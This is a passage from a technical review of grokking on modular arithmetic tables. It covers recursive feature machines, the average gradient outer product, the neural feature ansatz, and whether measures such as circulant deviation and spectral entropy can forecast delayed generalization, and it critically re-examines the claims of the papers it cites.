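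Each round of the linear RFM finds the smallest weights that fit the known entries and then updates the features with a power of the AGOP. They proved that wherever this loop comes to rest, the completed matrix Y satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of

$$\sum_j \psi(\sigma_j(Y)) \quad\text{subject to the known entries},$$

where σ_j are the singular values of Y and the power determines ψ. The power s = 1/2 from the modular experiments corresponds to the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm), a standard stand-in for low rank. The power s = 1 corresponds to the sum of their logarithms, which favours low rank more strongly. For powers between these two, the linear RFM is a rewritten form of an older method, iteratively reweighted least squares, and inherits its convergence proofs.

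Convergence does not guarantee that the method recovers the right matrix. For matrix completion, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy only conjecture that their method finds the true matrix with high probability, given enough entries and standard conditions. Their experiments support this conjecture. On matrices with 100 or 200 rows and columns and ranks of 5 to 15, the method with s = 1 sometimes needed thousands fewer entries than nuclear norm minimization or deep linear networks. Mallinar and colleagues cite the work as showing that linear RFMs can provably complete low-rank matrices, which is slightly more than it proves.

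A preference for low rank, as in matrix completion, would fill in the blanks of the modular table incorrectly. Each answer defines a matrix with a 1 in the cells that hold that answer and a 0 in the others. This matrix has a single 1 in every row and column, so its rank is p, the highest possible. If some of the 1s are missing, filling those cells with 0 instead of the correct 1 gives a matrix of lower rank and the smallest possible nuclear norm.

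Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, followed the linear RFM round by round. They allowed noisy labels, added a ridge penalty λ, and assumed that the inputs vary equally in all directions and that the labels come from a low-rank matrix. With unlimited data, each direction evolves separately. If μ is the strength of a direction in the true matrix and b² its weight in the features, then b² starts at 1 and in each round changes to

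$$b^2 \;\leftarrow\; \sqrt{\,\epsilon + \mu\left(\frac{b^2}{b^2+\lambda}\right)^{2}},$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps weights from reaching zero. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, a direction with μ = 1 has weight 0.909 after the first update, 0.901 after the second, and settles near 0.9. An irrelevant direction (μ = 0) drops to 0.001 at once and stays there.

The first update therefore finds the relevant directions, and later rounds only adjust their weights. Cheng and colleagues also proved that with n examples and d input coordinates, the learned features stay within an error of order √(d/n) of this path in every round, even though all rounds reuse the same data. In the modular experiments, by contrast, the features take around ten rounds to become useful.

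### Useful features from a poor predictor

The theoretical result closest to grokking is about ordinary kernels. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, studied labels of the form h(Ux), where h is a polynomial and U picks out r directions of the d-dimensional input x, which span the "central subspace". The inputs are random lists of +1 and −1, and r stays fixed as d grows.

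A kernel machine with a fixed kernel needs about d^m examples to learn a polynomial of degree m. With fewer examples, it learns only the lower-degree part of the function. Zhu and colleagues proved that the leading r eigenvectors of the fitted machine's AGOP recover the central subspace if this lower-degree part involves all r relevant directions and no single input coordinate dominates them. The machine's predictions may still be poor. One RFM update then stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged relative to one another.

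One of Zhu and colleagues' test functions adds a linear term and a fourth-degree term in the same direction. The linear term is easy to learn and reveals the direction, so the fourth-degree term can then be learned in one dimension instead of 100. In experiments with 100 input coordinates, the AGOP found the direction while the test loss was still large, and further RFM rounds reduced the loss. So far, only experiments show that further rounds help. The proof covers only the first update, and Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the second fit is accurate.

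So features can improve before predictions do, as they do in the kernel grokking experiments. But the proof relies on an easy part of the function to reveal the right directions, and modular addition has no such part. Since each answer occurs once in every row and column of the addition table, the best additive approximation to "the answer is ℓ" over the whole table is the constant 1/p. All the information is in the interaction of the two operands, a degree-2 term.

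For a term of degree 2, the theorem requires more than d² examples. With 122 input coordinates, d² is 14,884, four times the number of cells in the addition table modulo 61. The theorem's assumptions also fail here, because the inputs are one-hot pairs rather than random signs and the number of directions an RFM uses grows with p. The RFM still finds its features from half of the table, and no existing theorem explains how.

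## The same features in neural networks, 2024 and 2025

Neural networks trained on the same tables as the kernel machines also develop striped feature matrices. Mallinar and colleagues trained small networks on all four operations modulo 61 and compared the networks' weights with an RFM's features. The match is close, but part of it would appear in almost any model that solves the task.

### One hidden layer

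Their network computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x), \qquad \sigma(z) = z^2,$$

where x is the one-hot pair with its 122 coordinates. W₁ maps x to 1,024 hidden values, σ squares each of them, and W₂ turns the squares into 61 scores. Mallinar and colleagues trained it on a random half of the table with squared error and batches of 32 pairs. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in weight decay, which they set to 1.0. A run lasted 50 epochs, or about 2,900 steps. Training accuracy reached 100% while test accuracy was still at 0%, and test accuracy later climbed quickly to 100%.

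Because of the squaring, this network is a close relative of the quadratic kernel machine. In both models the score of answer c is xᵀQ_c x for some symmetric matrix Q_c:

$$Q_c^{\text{net}} = \sum_j (W_2)_{cj}\, w_j w_j^\top, \qquad Q_c^{\text{kernel}} = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, M x_i x_i^\top M,$$

where w_j holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron j. The two models find Q_c in very different ways, but they compute the same type of function.

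### Comparing weights with gradients

The network's output depends on x only through W₁x, and the inner product of W₁x and W₁x′ is xᵀ(W₁ᵀW₁)x′, so the neural feature matrix W₁ᵀW₁ plays the role that M plays in the quadratic kernel. Under the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, this matrix should be proportional to a power of the network's AGOP.

Mallinar and colleagues used the square root of the AGOP, as in their RFM. Its Pearson correlation with the neural feature matrix was 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division. Both matrices had circulant blocks, which for multiplication and division became visible after reordering by the discrete logarithm.

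The square root can be derived from a two-layer network without the squaring, whose AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. Weight decay pushes the two layers into balance, so that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. The AGOP then becomes (W₁ᵀW₁)², and its square root is W₁ᵀW₁. With L layers the right power is 1/L, as Boix-Adsera and colleagues confirmed in experiments. The power is therefore a free parameter of the ansatz that depends on the network's depth.

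A correlation above 0.9 doesn't establish that two matrices have the same stripes, because their diagonals can produce it. When Mallinar and colleagues plotted the RFM's matrices for addition and subtraction, they left out the diagonals to make the stripes easier to see. For two 122 × 122 matrices with the same constant diagonal but unrelated stripes, the correlation is about 0.62 if the stripes vary by 10% of the diagonal's size, and about 0.95 if they vary by 3%. The plots do show stripes in both matrices. A correlation computed without the diagonals would show whether they are the same stripes.

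### Random circulant inputs

If a network is slow to generalize because it first has to build these features, supplying them should shorten the delay. Mallinar and colleagues multiplied every input by the fourth root of a random block-circulant matrix, made the same way as for the kernel machines. They trained the network on 17.5% of the table, about 650 cells.

Networks given these inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay. Those given plain one-hot inputs had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs, or some 60,000 steps, which is about 20 times as many as in the runs on half the table. The results were similar for addition and multiplication.

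The features are therefore sufficient for networks too, and they reduce both the data and the time a network needs. This does not establish whether networks normally generalize by building these features through something like the AGOP.

### Penalizing the gradients

Mallinar and colleagues approached that question through weight decay. On the first layer, weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is the trace of W₁ᵀW₁ (the sum of its diagonal entries). If W₁ᵀW₁ follows the AGOP, penalizing the AGOP's trace should have a similar effect. The parallel is loose, because if W₁ᵀW₁ follows the square root of the AGOP, the exact counterpart is the trace of that square root.

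Mallinar and colleagues tested this on addition with a smaller network of 512 hidden neurons, trained on 40% of the addition table. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, which unlike AdamW does not adapt its step sizes. The network grokked with either weight decay or the AGOP penalty, but without any penalty its test accuracy never reached 100%. They take this as further evidence that networks solve modular arithmetic by using the AGOP to learn features.

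It is weak evidence for that, because the trace ignores the off-diagonal entries, including the stripes that link the operands. The trace equals the average squared size of the network's input gradients, so the penalty only discourages sensitivity to the inputs.

In a simple model, the penalty even favours memorization. Let the predictor be a table of scores B_c(i, j) for each answer c, extended to other inputs by

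$$f_c(x) = \sum_{i,j} B_c(i,j)\,x_{1,i}\,x_{2,j}.$$

The derivative at the cell (a, b) toward another first operand i is then B_c(i, b), the score of another cell in the same column. The trace of the AGOP is the sum of squared scores in a training cell's row and column, averaged over training cells. A perfect addition table modulo 61 has one score of 1 in each cell, so its trace is 122. A table that is right on the 40% of cells used for training and zero elsewhere has a trace of about 50. Something besides the penalty must rule out this second table, such as the limited width of the network or the path that gradient descent takes.

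### Jacobian penalties and sparse data

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same penalty from a different theory. Its method, GrokAlign, penalizes the squared size of the Jacobian (the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the inputs) at the training points. The average of this squared size over those points is exactly the AGOP's trace. On modular addition, GrokAlign cut the mean time to grok from 265 epochs to 166 across ten random starts. Two other methods did worse. Grokfast, which amplifies certain gradient signals, took 251 epochs, not significantly fewer than the baseline, and networks trained with OrthoGrad never grokked. On a sparse parity task, GrokAlign cut the time from 2,000 epochs to 101.

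Walker and colleagues' explanation is a property called normal alignment. A classifier is normal-aligned if, at each training input xᵢ, its outputs change only along the direction of xᵢ. They prove that if the size of the Jacobian and offset is limited and the data are "sparse", the classifier with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned. "Sparse" here means that normal-aligned classifiers can change the loss on each example without affecting the loss on the others.

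The quadratic network above cannot be normal-aligned on a modular table. Its gradient for answer c is 2Q_c x, so alignment would make every training input an eigenvector of every Q_c. If two eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix have different eigenvalues, they are perpendicular. Two training pairs that share an operand are not perpendicular, so they would have the same eigenvalue. They would then get the same score for every answer, although their correct answers differ. For this network the table is not sparse in Walker and colleagues' sense, and their theorem does not explain why the penalty helps.

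They also applied the idea to RFMs by starting M from the covariance of the inputs instead of the identity. On a collection of tabular datasets, this lowered average test accuracy from 84.9% to 83.2%. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the inputs overturned 68.3% of correct test predictions, down from 71.6%. They tried this variant only on tabular data, so its effect on grokking in kernel machines is unclear.

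### An equation for the trained weights

The ansatz began as an observation, and its formula has no derivation from the way networks train. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced it with an equation they could prove, the Features at Convergence Theorem. It is the general form of the formula behind their update rule, and it applies to any weight matrix W that a network uses only through products zᵢ = Whᵢ, where hᵢ is the input that reaches W on training example i. If the penalty is (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, then at a point of zero gradient

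$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i}\,h_i^\top .$$

The earlier two-line proof works in any layer because, by the chain rule, Wᵀ(∂ℓᵢ/∂zᵢ) is ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ.

A model with one weight is enough to check the formula. Let f(x) = wx, with a single example x = 1, y = 1, the loss ½(w − 1)² and weight decay λ = 0.1. Training stops at w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909. The derivative of the loss with respect to the input is w(w − 1) ≈ −0.083, and dividing by −0.1 gives 0.83, which is w². The error left after training is small, but so is λ, and their ratio contains the information about the weights. Without weight decay, the formula gives zero divided by zero for a network that fits its data exactly.

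Unlike the ansatz, the theorem has no exponent to choose. On five-layer networks trained to classify digits and small photographs, its right-hand side generally matched WᵀW better than the AGOP did at the end of training. But the theorem applies only once training has converged. On the photographs, the correlation between its right-hand side and WᵀW was low for most epochs and rose sharply near the end. This is a serious limitation for studying how features develop during training, as in grokking, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues acknowledge it.

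### A rival update for the RFM

The theorem can also drive an RFM, with a new M that aims to satisfy the equation. In ridge regression with squared error, the weight αᵢ of a training input equals (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(nλ), the remaining error divided by nλ. Substituting this into the theorem removes λ:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^n J(x_i)^\top \alpha_i\, x_i^\top, \qquad G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(x_i)^\top J(x_i),$$

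where J(xᵢ) is the Jacobian of the fitted machine. The AGOP, G, multiplies each Jacobian by itself, and F multiplies it by the training input and its weights. For kernels that depend only on xᵀMx′, the new rule is

$$M_{t+1} = (F_t M_t)^{1/2}.$$

If F equals M, the rule leaves M unchanged, so a fixed point of the loop satisfies the theorem's equation. The factor M_t comes from averaging with the previous round's matrix. Without this averaging, the loop often failed to converge on modular arithmetic.

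On addition modulo 61, this rule and the AGOP weight pairs of training inputs by almost proportional factors (R² = 0.987), which may be explained by the case of the quadratic kernel. There, up to a constant, the factor is xᵢᵀMxⱼ for the new rule and xᵢᵀMSMxⱼ for the AGOP, where S is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs. On a random half of the table, S is roughly the identity divided by 61, apart from entries linking the two operands, which have no systematic pattern. The factors are then nearly proportional if M gives its important directions about equal weight, because M² is then nearly a multiple of M.

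On 120 tabular datasets the two rules also had similar average accuracies, 85.0% for the new rule and 85.1% for the AGOP, compared with 83.7% for a fixed kernel. Boix-Adsera and colleagues conclude that the AGOP loop can be seen as an attempt to minimize the kernel machine's error plus a penalty on the squared weights of W, where M = WᵀW. A network with weight decay minimizes a similar sum, which may explain why the two models learn similar features.

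### A case where the ansatz fails

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed data on which the AGOP and the trained weights disagree almost completely. The target is

$$y = 0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4.$$

Nearly every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0). One in 100,000 is instead drawn at random, with each coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2.

The AGOP averages over the data, so the common input dominates it. At that input, the target's gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), which contributes 0.0004 to the diagonal entries for x₁ and x₂. The rare inputs contribute only about 0.000017 to the entries for x₃ and x₄. Weight decay favours the smallest weights that compute the function, however rarely an input occurs. The coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times that of x₁x₂, and a network that fits the target exactly with the smallest weights has diagonal entries in WᵀW about 14 times as large for x₃ and x₄ as for x₁ and x₂.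 The larger diagonal entries are therefore those for x₁ and x₂ in the AGOP, but those for x₃ and x₄ in WᵀW.

They trained a network with 10 hidden neurons on this problem for a million steps. The cosine similarity of WᵀW with the AGOP was below 0.068, while its similarity with the theorem's formula reached 0.994. They also proved that the data and the weight decay can be chosen to make the similarity with the AGOP as close to zero as desired, whatever power of the AGOP is used.

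The ansatz therefore does not hold for all trained networks. The example depends on a large mismatch between how often an input occurs and how much weight the network needs to handle it. A random half of a modular table has no such mismatch, because every operand value is about equally common and plays the same role. The correlations Mallinar and colleagues measured there are still good evidence that the ansatz roughly holds for that task.

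### Stripes from any rule that adds

That the two models have striped AGOPs shows less about how they learn than it seems to, because stripes follow from the predictions themselves. Suppose the score of answer c in cell (i, j) depends only on how far c is from the right answer, so that B_c(i, j) = g(i + j − c) for some function g. The Fourier multiplication algorithm has this form, and so does any weighted sum of the cosines that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. Using the derivatives above, the AGOP entry that links first operand i to second operand j is

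$$\frac1n\sum_{(a,b)\ \text{in training}} r\big((i-j)-(a-b)\big), \qquad r(s) = \sum_u g(u)\,g(u+s).$$

This depends on i and j only through i − j, so the block is exactly circulant for every training set and training method.

If the scores are perfect, with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, the entry is the share of training cells whose difference a − b equals i − j. In the table modulo 5 from the first section, 16 cells are filled, and the differences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 occur 2, 4, 4, 2 and 4 times. Any model that computes addition in this way, whether a kernel machine, a network or a program written by hand, has stripes of 0.125, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25.

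Stripes in W₁ᵀW₁ are stronger evidence, because many sets of weights compute the same function and training could have produced a different set. Boix-Adsera and colleagues' equation limits which sets are possible at convergence by relating the weights to gradients and inputs.

### Which frequencies networks use

The diagonal blocks of the AGOP also reflect the algorithm. Under the same assumption, the entry that links two values i and i′ of one operand is r(i − i′). If the scores combine cosines of several frequencies, r is a sum of the same cosines with squared weights. The entries off the diagonal of each block are then equal only if all the non-zero frequencies have equal weight. Mallinar and colleagues report such blocks for both their networks and the RFM, so networks with 1,024 neurons appear to use all frequencies about equally. A model that used only five frequencies would have waves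 in its diagonal blocks too.

Other work supports the idea that wide networks cover the frequencies evenly. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a network with 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23 used all 11 distinct frequencies. The frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner usually starts out large, with well-matched phases in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in a network with 1,024 neurons trained on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15, each neuron learned one frequency and the frequencies were spread nearly uniformly across neurons. Both networks were trained on the full addition table.

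This pattern does not always appear. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, showed that a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on one frequency. The encoding can also affect the order in which a network learns frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) replaced the one-hot list with a pattern of three waves of unequal strength, shifted by *a* steps to represent the number *a*. A quadratic network trained on this encoding learned the strongest wave first and the others after it. One-hot lists contain every non-zero frequency equally, so they set no such order. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) changed the learning rule for networks trained on addition modulo 31. One modified rule produced a network that spread its dependence over more frequencies than the reference network did.

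Networks that add by rotation can also differ in the scores they give to wrong answers. The network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* uses the same weights for both operands, adds their two encodings and then applies its nonlinearity. In an idealized version with squaring, this produces extra peaks in the scores at twice each operand, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the highest peak is at 11 and the extra peaks are at 6 and 16. The Fourier multiplication algorithm also uses waves and gets every sum right, but it gives all wrong answers the same score, so the two models compute different functions.

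The shared features are therefore good evidence that the RFM and Mallinar and colleagues' wide networks represent numbers in the same way, arranging the operands around a cycle and using all frequencies. They are much weaker evidence that the two models learn in the same way, or that smaller networks and transformers use the same mix. Similar features do not guarantee similar accuracy either. Pasternak (2025) found in *K-Inverse-RFM* that RFMs do significantly worse than networks when the training labels are noisy or unevenly distributed, even though the two learn similar features.

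## Whether feature measures predict the transition

The stripes in an RFM's feature matrix start to form several rounds before its test accuracy rises, so a single number that tracks them might predict the jump in accuracy. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) define a progress measure as a quantity that depends on the current state of training and predicts the time to success. Nanda and colleagues also want a measure to vary more smoothly than the jump and to be causally linked to it.

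To forecast a jump, a measure must also be computable while the outcome is still unknown. A measure that requires the finished model, or the algorithm the model will arrive at, can explain a jump afterwards but can't predict it. Most measures have this limitation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, researchers typically derive a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to saved earlier versions of the model.

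### Measures for neural networks

Barak and colleagues studied networks that learn the parity of the signs at k fixed positions in a list of n random signs. Accuracy stays near 50% for a long time and then rises quickly. For a simplified network, they proved that when n is large, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before convergence.

Their theory explains what happens during that time. Let f be 1 for inputs that activate a neuron and 0 for all others, and let f̂(S) be the average of f(x) times the product of the signs in S. Then f has a Fourier gap of size γ at S if

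$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set S⁻ with one position fewer than S and every set S⁺ with one position more. At the first step of gradient descent, the gradient for a relevant input has the size of one of the coefficients on the left, and the gradient for an irrelevant input has the size of one on the right. Take five signs, a label that is the product of the first two, and a neuron whose weights are all 1. The coefficients are 3/16 and 1/16, so the gap is 1/8 and the two relevant weights get gradients three times as large as the others.

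The useful signal is therefore present from the first step, but computing the gap requires S, which the network is supposed to learn.

Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Computing it does not require knowing S, and it distinguished steady learning of a parity from training on noise. Mallinar and colleagues rightly count the Fourier gap among the measures that need insight into the finished algorithm, but weight movement does not need that insight. The natural counterpart in an RFM is the distance of M from its starting value, which they do not report.

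Nanda and colleagues built two measures from the five frequencies that their transformer used to add modulo 113. Let ℓ contain the network's scores for all pairs, and let P keep only the waves cos(2πk(a+b)/p) and sin(2πk(a+b)/p) at those five frequencies. The two altered sets of scores are

$$\ell^{\text{res}} = \bar\ell + P\ell, \qquad \ell^{\text{exc}} = \ell - P\ell,$$

where ℓ̄ is the constant term. Restricted loss is the loss of the first, so it measures how well the network would do with the final algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss of the second on the training data. It rises when the network comes to depend on those frequencies for answers that it had previously memorized.

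Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized its training data and restricted loss stayed high. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss were flat, while excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The sparsity of the weights in Fourier space, which Mallinar and colleagues cite as another early measure, rose sharply only in this last phase.

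Restricted loss thus falls early and for a good reason, but it is computed from five frequencies found in the finished network, and a network with different starting weights may settle on different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended both losses to other group operations, and the jump again came only after restricted loss had started to fall.

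The inverse participation ratio (IPR) requires less of the answer. For the Fourier transform v of one neuron's weights and a whole number r > 1,

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |v_k|^{2r}}{\left(\sum_k |v_k|^2\right)^r}.$$

With r = 2, a neuron that uses a single frequency has an IPR of 1, and one that uses 56 frequencies equally has an IPR of 1/56. Computing the IPR requires knowing only that the solution consists of waves, not which waves. *Grokking modular arithmetic* introduced the measure for this task and reports that grokking begins around when the IPR starts to grow much faster. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), the average IPR of a network that learned to add four numbers modulo 11 rose throughout training.

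A rising inverse participation ratio (IPR) shows that weights are becoming periodic, whether or not generalization is delayed. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared a network that grokked modular addition with one that learned it steadily, and found similar average IPRs of 0.43 and 0.53. Other Fourier measures may not change before test accuracy improves. The two measures in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) are "aligned with the late improvement in test accuracy".

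### Circulant deviation and AGOP alignment

Mallinar and colleagues defined two measures for RFMs. Circulant deviation measures how far the lower left block C of the feature matrix is from having constant stripes. It adds up the squared differences between the entries on each wrapped diagonal and that diagonal's mean m_d, and divides by the sum of all squared entries:

$$\mathcal{D}(C) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}\;\sum_{d=0}^{p-1}\;\sum_{j-i\,\equiv\, d} \left(C_{ij} - m_d\right)^2 .$$

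Here are three invented blocks for p = 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5&1&2\\ 2&5&1\\ 1&2&5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 5&1&2\\ 2&4&1\\ 1&2&6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1\\ 1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left block is exactly circulant, so its deviation is 0. The main diagonal of the middle block is 5, 4 and 6, whose squared differences from their mean add up to 2. All the block's squared entries add up to 92, so the deviation is 2/92, or about 0.02. The right block is an identity matrix with its diagonal of ones shifted by one place, so its deviation is also 0.

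The printed definition moves row ℓ of the block ℓ places to the right and compares the entries in each column. This lines up the stripes of a Hankel block, but the rows of a strictly circulant block have to move left. The printed definition would give the left-hand block above a deviation of 0.29. The published curves end close to zero, so the computation presumably used the correct direction for each operation.

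The other measure, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the AGOP at the end of the run:

$$\rho(G_t, G_*) = \frac{\sum_{j,k} (G_t)_{jk}\,(G_*)_{jk}}{\|G_t\|\,\|G_*\|},$$

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It requires no knowledge of stripes, and for multiplication and division it works without reordering by the discrete logarithm.

On all four operations modulo 61, both measures improved gradually during the early rounds, while test accuracy and test loss stayed flat. Mallinar and colleagues describe the change in deviation as nearly linear over the first ten rounds.

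In the neural networks, the measures improved for 5 to 10 epochs (about 300 to 600 optimization steps) while test loss stayed high. Alignment rose almost linearly from the start on every operation. Deviation improved early for multiplication and division, but only after a delay for addition and subtraction.

### What low deviation and high alignment leave open

Mallinar and colleagues call their measures "a posteriori" indicators. Computing deviation requires knowing that the solution is striped and, for multiplication, how to order the rows. Computing alignment requires the finished model.

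Alignment has a further problem. It measures how similar the current AGOP is to the last AGOP of the run, so it always ends at 1, even if the model never generalizes. A rising curve shows that the features are approaching their final form, but not whether those features help the model generalize.

Deviation has a fixed target, but a block can reach it without being useful. A block with no stripes can also come close if its entries have a large average. For a 61 × 61 block of noise with an average of zero, the deviation is about 0.98. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 5, the deviation is about 0.04. A low deviation should therefore be compared with that of an unstriped block with the same average.

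The shifted identity, whose deviation is exactly zero, is a more serious case. RFMs learn similar blocks on the symmetric splits of Tomàs and colleagues, where test accuracy is about 0%. This would mean that deviation can be near zero in a run that fails completely.

Neither group published the deviation of a failed run, so this is an inference, but the plots support it. Tomàs and colleagues show the features learned for addition modulo 29 next to the matrix of the matching relabelling, (a, b) → (b − k, a + k). That matrix has one shifted identity in each off-diagonal block, and the learned features have their most visible stripes in the same places. The plots do not show how large the fainter entries are. If these scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 5% of the stripe's height, and the stripe were uniform in height, the deviation would be about 0.06, and a successful run also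 ends near zero.

On random training sets, there is good evidence that stripes matter, because kernel machines given random circulant features generalize immediately. Deviation falls there because the features are gaining a structure that helps the machine generalize. But predicting the transition would also require a rule, such as "accuracy will jump within three rounds once deviation is below 0.2", fitted on some runs and tested on others. Mallinar and colleagues give no such rule, and they show progress curves only for runs that eventually generalized.

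They also describe the transition as "completely determined by feature learning". This is true by construction for an RFM, because once the training set and the kernel are fixed, M determines the next fit, which determines every test prediction. The starting matrix determines the whole run in the same sense, so a forecast is useful only if it takes less computation than running the remaining rounds. That is hard to achieve for an RFM modulo 61, where each round only requires solving a system of about 1,860 equations. The leave-one-out error could in principle be computed from the training cells alone, but it estimates the current test error, so it should be flat as well.

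### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in the abilities of language models come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent jumps, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change. For example, if a model has to get ten tokens right in a row, each with the same probability, raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.99 raises the share of fully correct answers from 0.1% to 3% to 35% to 90%. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

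The flat test loss is good evidence against this argument for the jump over an RFM's training rounds, because squared error is continuous. This evidence does not apply to the jump with more training data, which Mallinar and colleagues concede may be a mirage.

The reply doesn't rule out that some other continuous measure of the outputs changes earlier. Suppose the 60 wrong answers have scores scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the right answer's score rises from 0 to 0.05. The squared error summed over all answers falls by only 6%, from 1.60 to 1.50, but the number of wrong answers that score higher than the right one falls from 30 to about 18 on average. Mallinar and colleagues plot accuracy and squared error, but not the right answer's rank.

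The results also support part of the mirage argument. The features change gradually, and the change shows in the predictions only late. So the jump in performance is real, but it does not come from a sudden change inside the model.

Research on language models has not settled the matter either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks with the probability of the correct choice and with a squared error. Performance still changed abruptly once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), results still fell into two separate groups, good and bad, under a continuous error score. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, which found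 no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. These studies mostly compare different models, so they provide little evidence about a jump within one training run.

### A claim to predict grokking in advance

The most specific claim of a forecast is in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, by Truong Xuan Khanh and colleagues. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, which is 1,881 cells, with ten random starts of up to 50,000 steps each. Every 200 steps, they recorded the 128 activations in the layer before the output for 512 training examples. From the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ₁₂₈ of the covariance matrix of these activations, they computed

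$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log 128}\sum_k q_k \log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

This normalized spectral entropy is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. It needs no test data and no knowledge of Fourier waves, so in principle it meets the condition that most other measures do not.

The entropy started at about 0.78 and fell during training. Test accuracy reached 99% after 14,360 steps on average. Khanh and colleagues report that in all ten runs the entropy fell below a critical value of 0.609 before test accuracy reached 99%, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

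The threshold does not support that claim. It is the average entropy at the moment of the jump, so some runs must jump while still above it. In a replication with five further runs, three did:

| Run | Step of the jump | Entropy at the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,300 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 11,300 | 0.617 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 9,200 | 0.654 |
| 4 | 26,500 | 0.621 |

Khanh and colleagues measured the lead of 1,020 steps from a different event, the first time that entropy dropped by more than 0.05 within five evaluations. On a task with permutations of five objects, where grokking came much sooner, this drop preceded the jump in only five of ten runs.

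To predict the remaining time ΔT, they fitted a power law to the distance from the threshold:

$$\Delta T \approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

This formula predicts that no time remains when the entropy reaches the threshold. With 1,020 steps to go, it puts the entropy about 0.036 above the threshold, which contradicts the claim that the entropy crosses the threshold before the transition.

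The forecast's headline average error is 4.1% of the total time to the jump, or about 590 steps. Khanh and colleagues measured this error immediately before the jump. They evaluated the model every 200 steps, so the jump was at most 200 steps away, and a forecast that it would happen immediately would have been off by no more than 1.4%.

The reported advance warning of 12,370 steps is also weaker than it sounds. It is counted from the first time the prediction came within 20% of the true value, which nobody can identify until the run is over. On average, this was about 2,000 steps into training, when the entropy had barely moved. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula predicts about 13,300 more steps, which is close to the average length of a run, so an early forecast mostly reflects how long runs typically last.

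The entropy carries some information about timing. The formula explains 54% of the variance in the remaining time, compared with 7% for the norm of the weights. Khanh and colleagues did not include elapsed training time in their comparison, but a rough calculation from the five runs in the table suggests that it would explain only about 12%. They put the 95% interval for a single forecast at about ±6,000 steps, which is a fairer summary than the 4.1%.

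They also tested whether falling entropy causes grokking. During training, they blended each example's activations with 10% of another example's, which kept the entropy high and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also held the norm of the weights to its usual path, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, so the norm does not explain the delay. They acknowledge that blending could slow learning in other ways. They also say that blending kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten blended runs without the norm control still grokked. If that description is correct, grokking does not require crossing the threshold.

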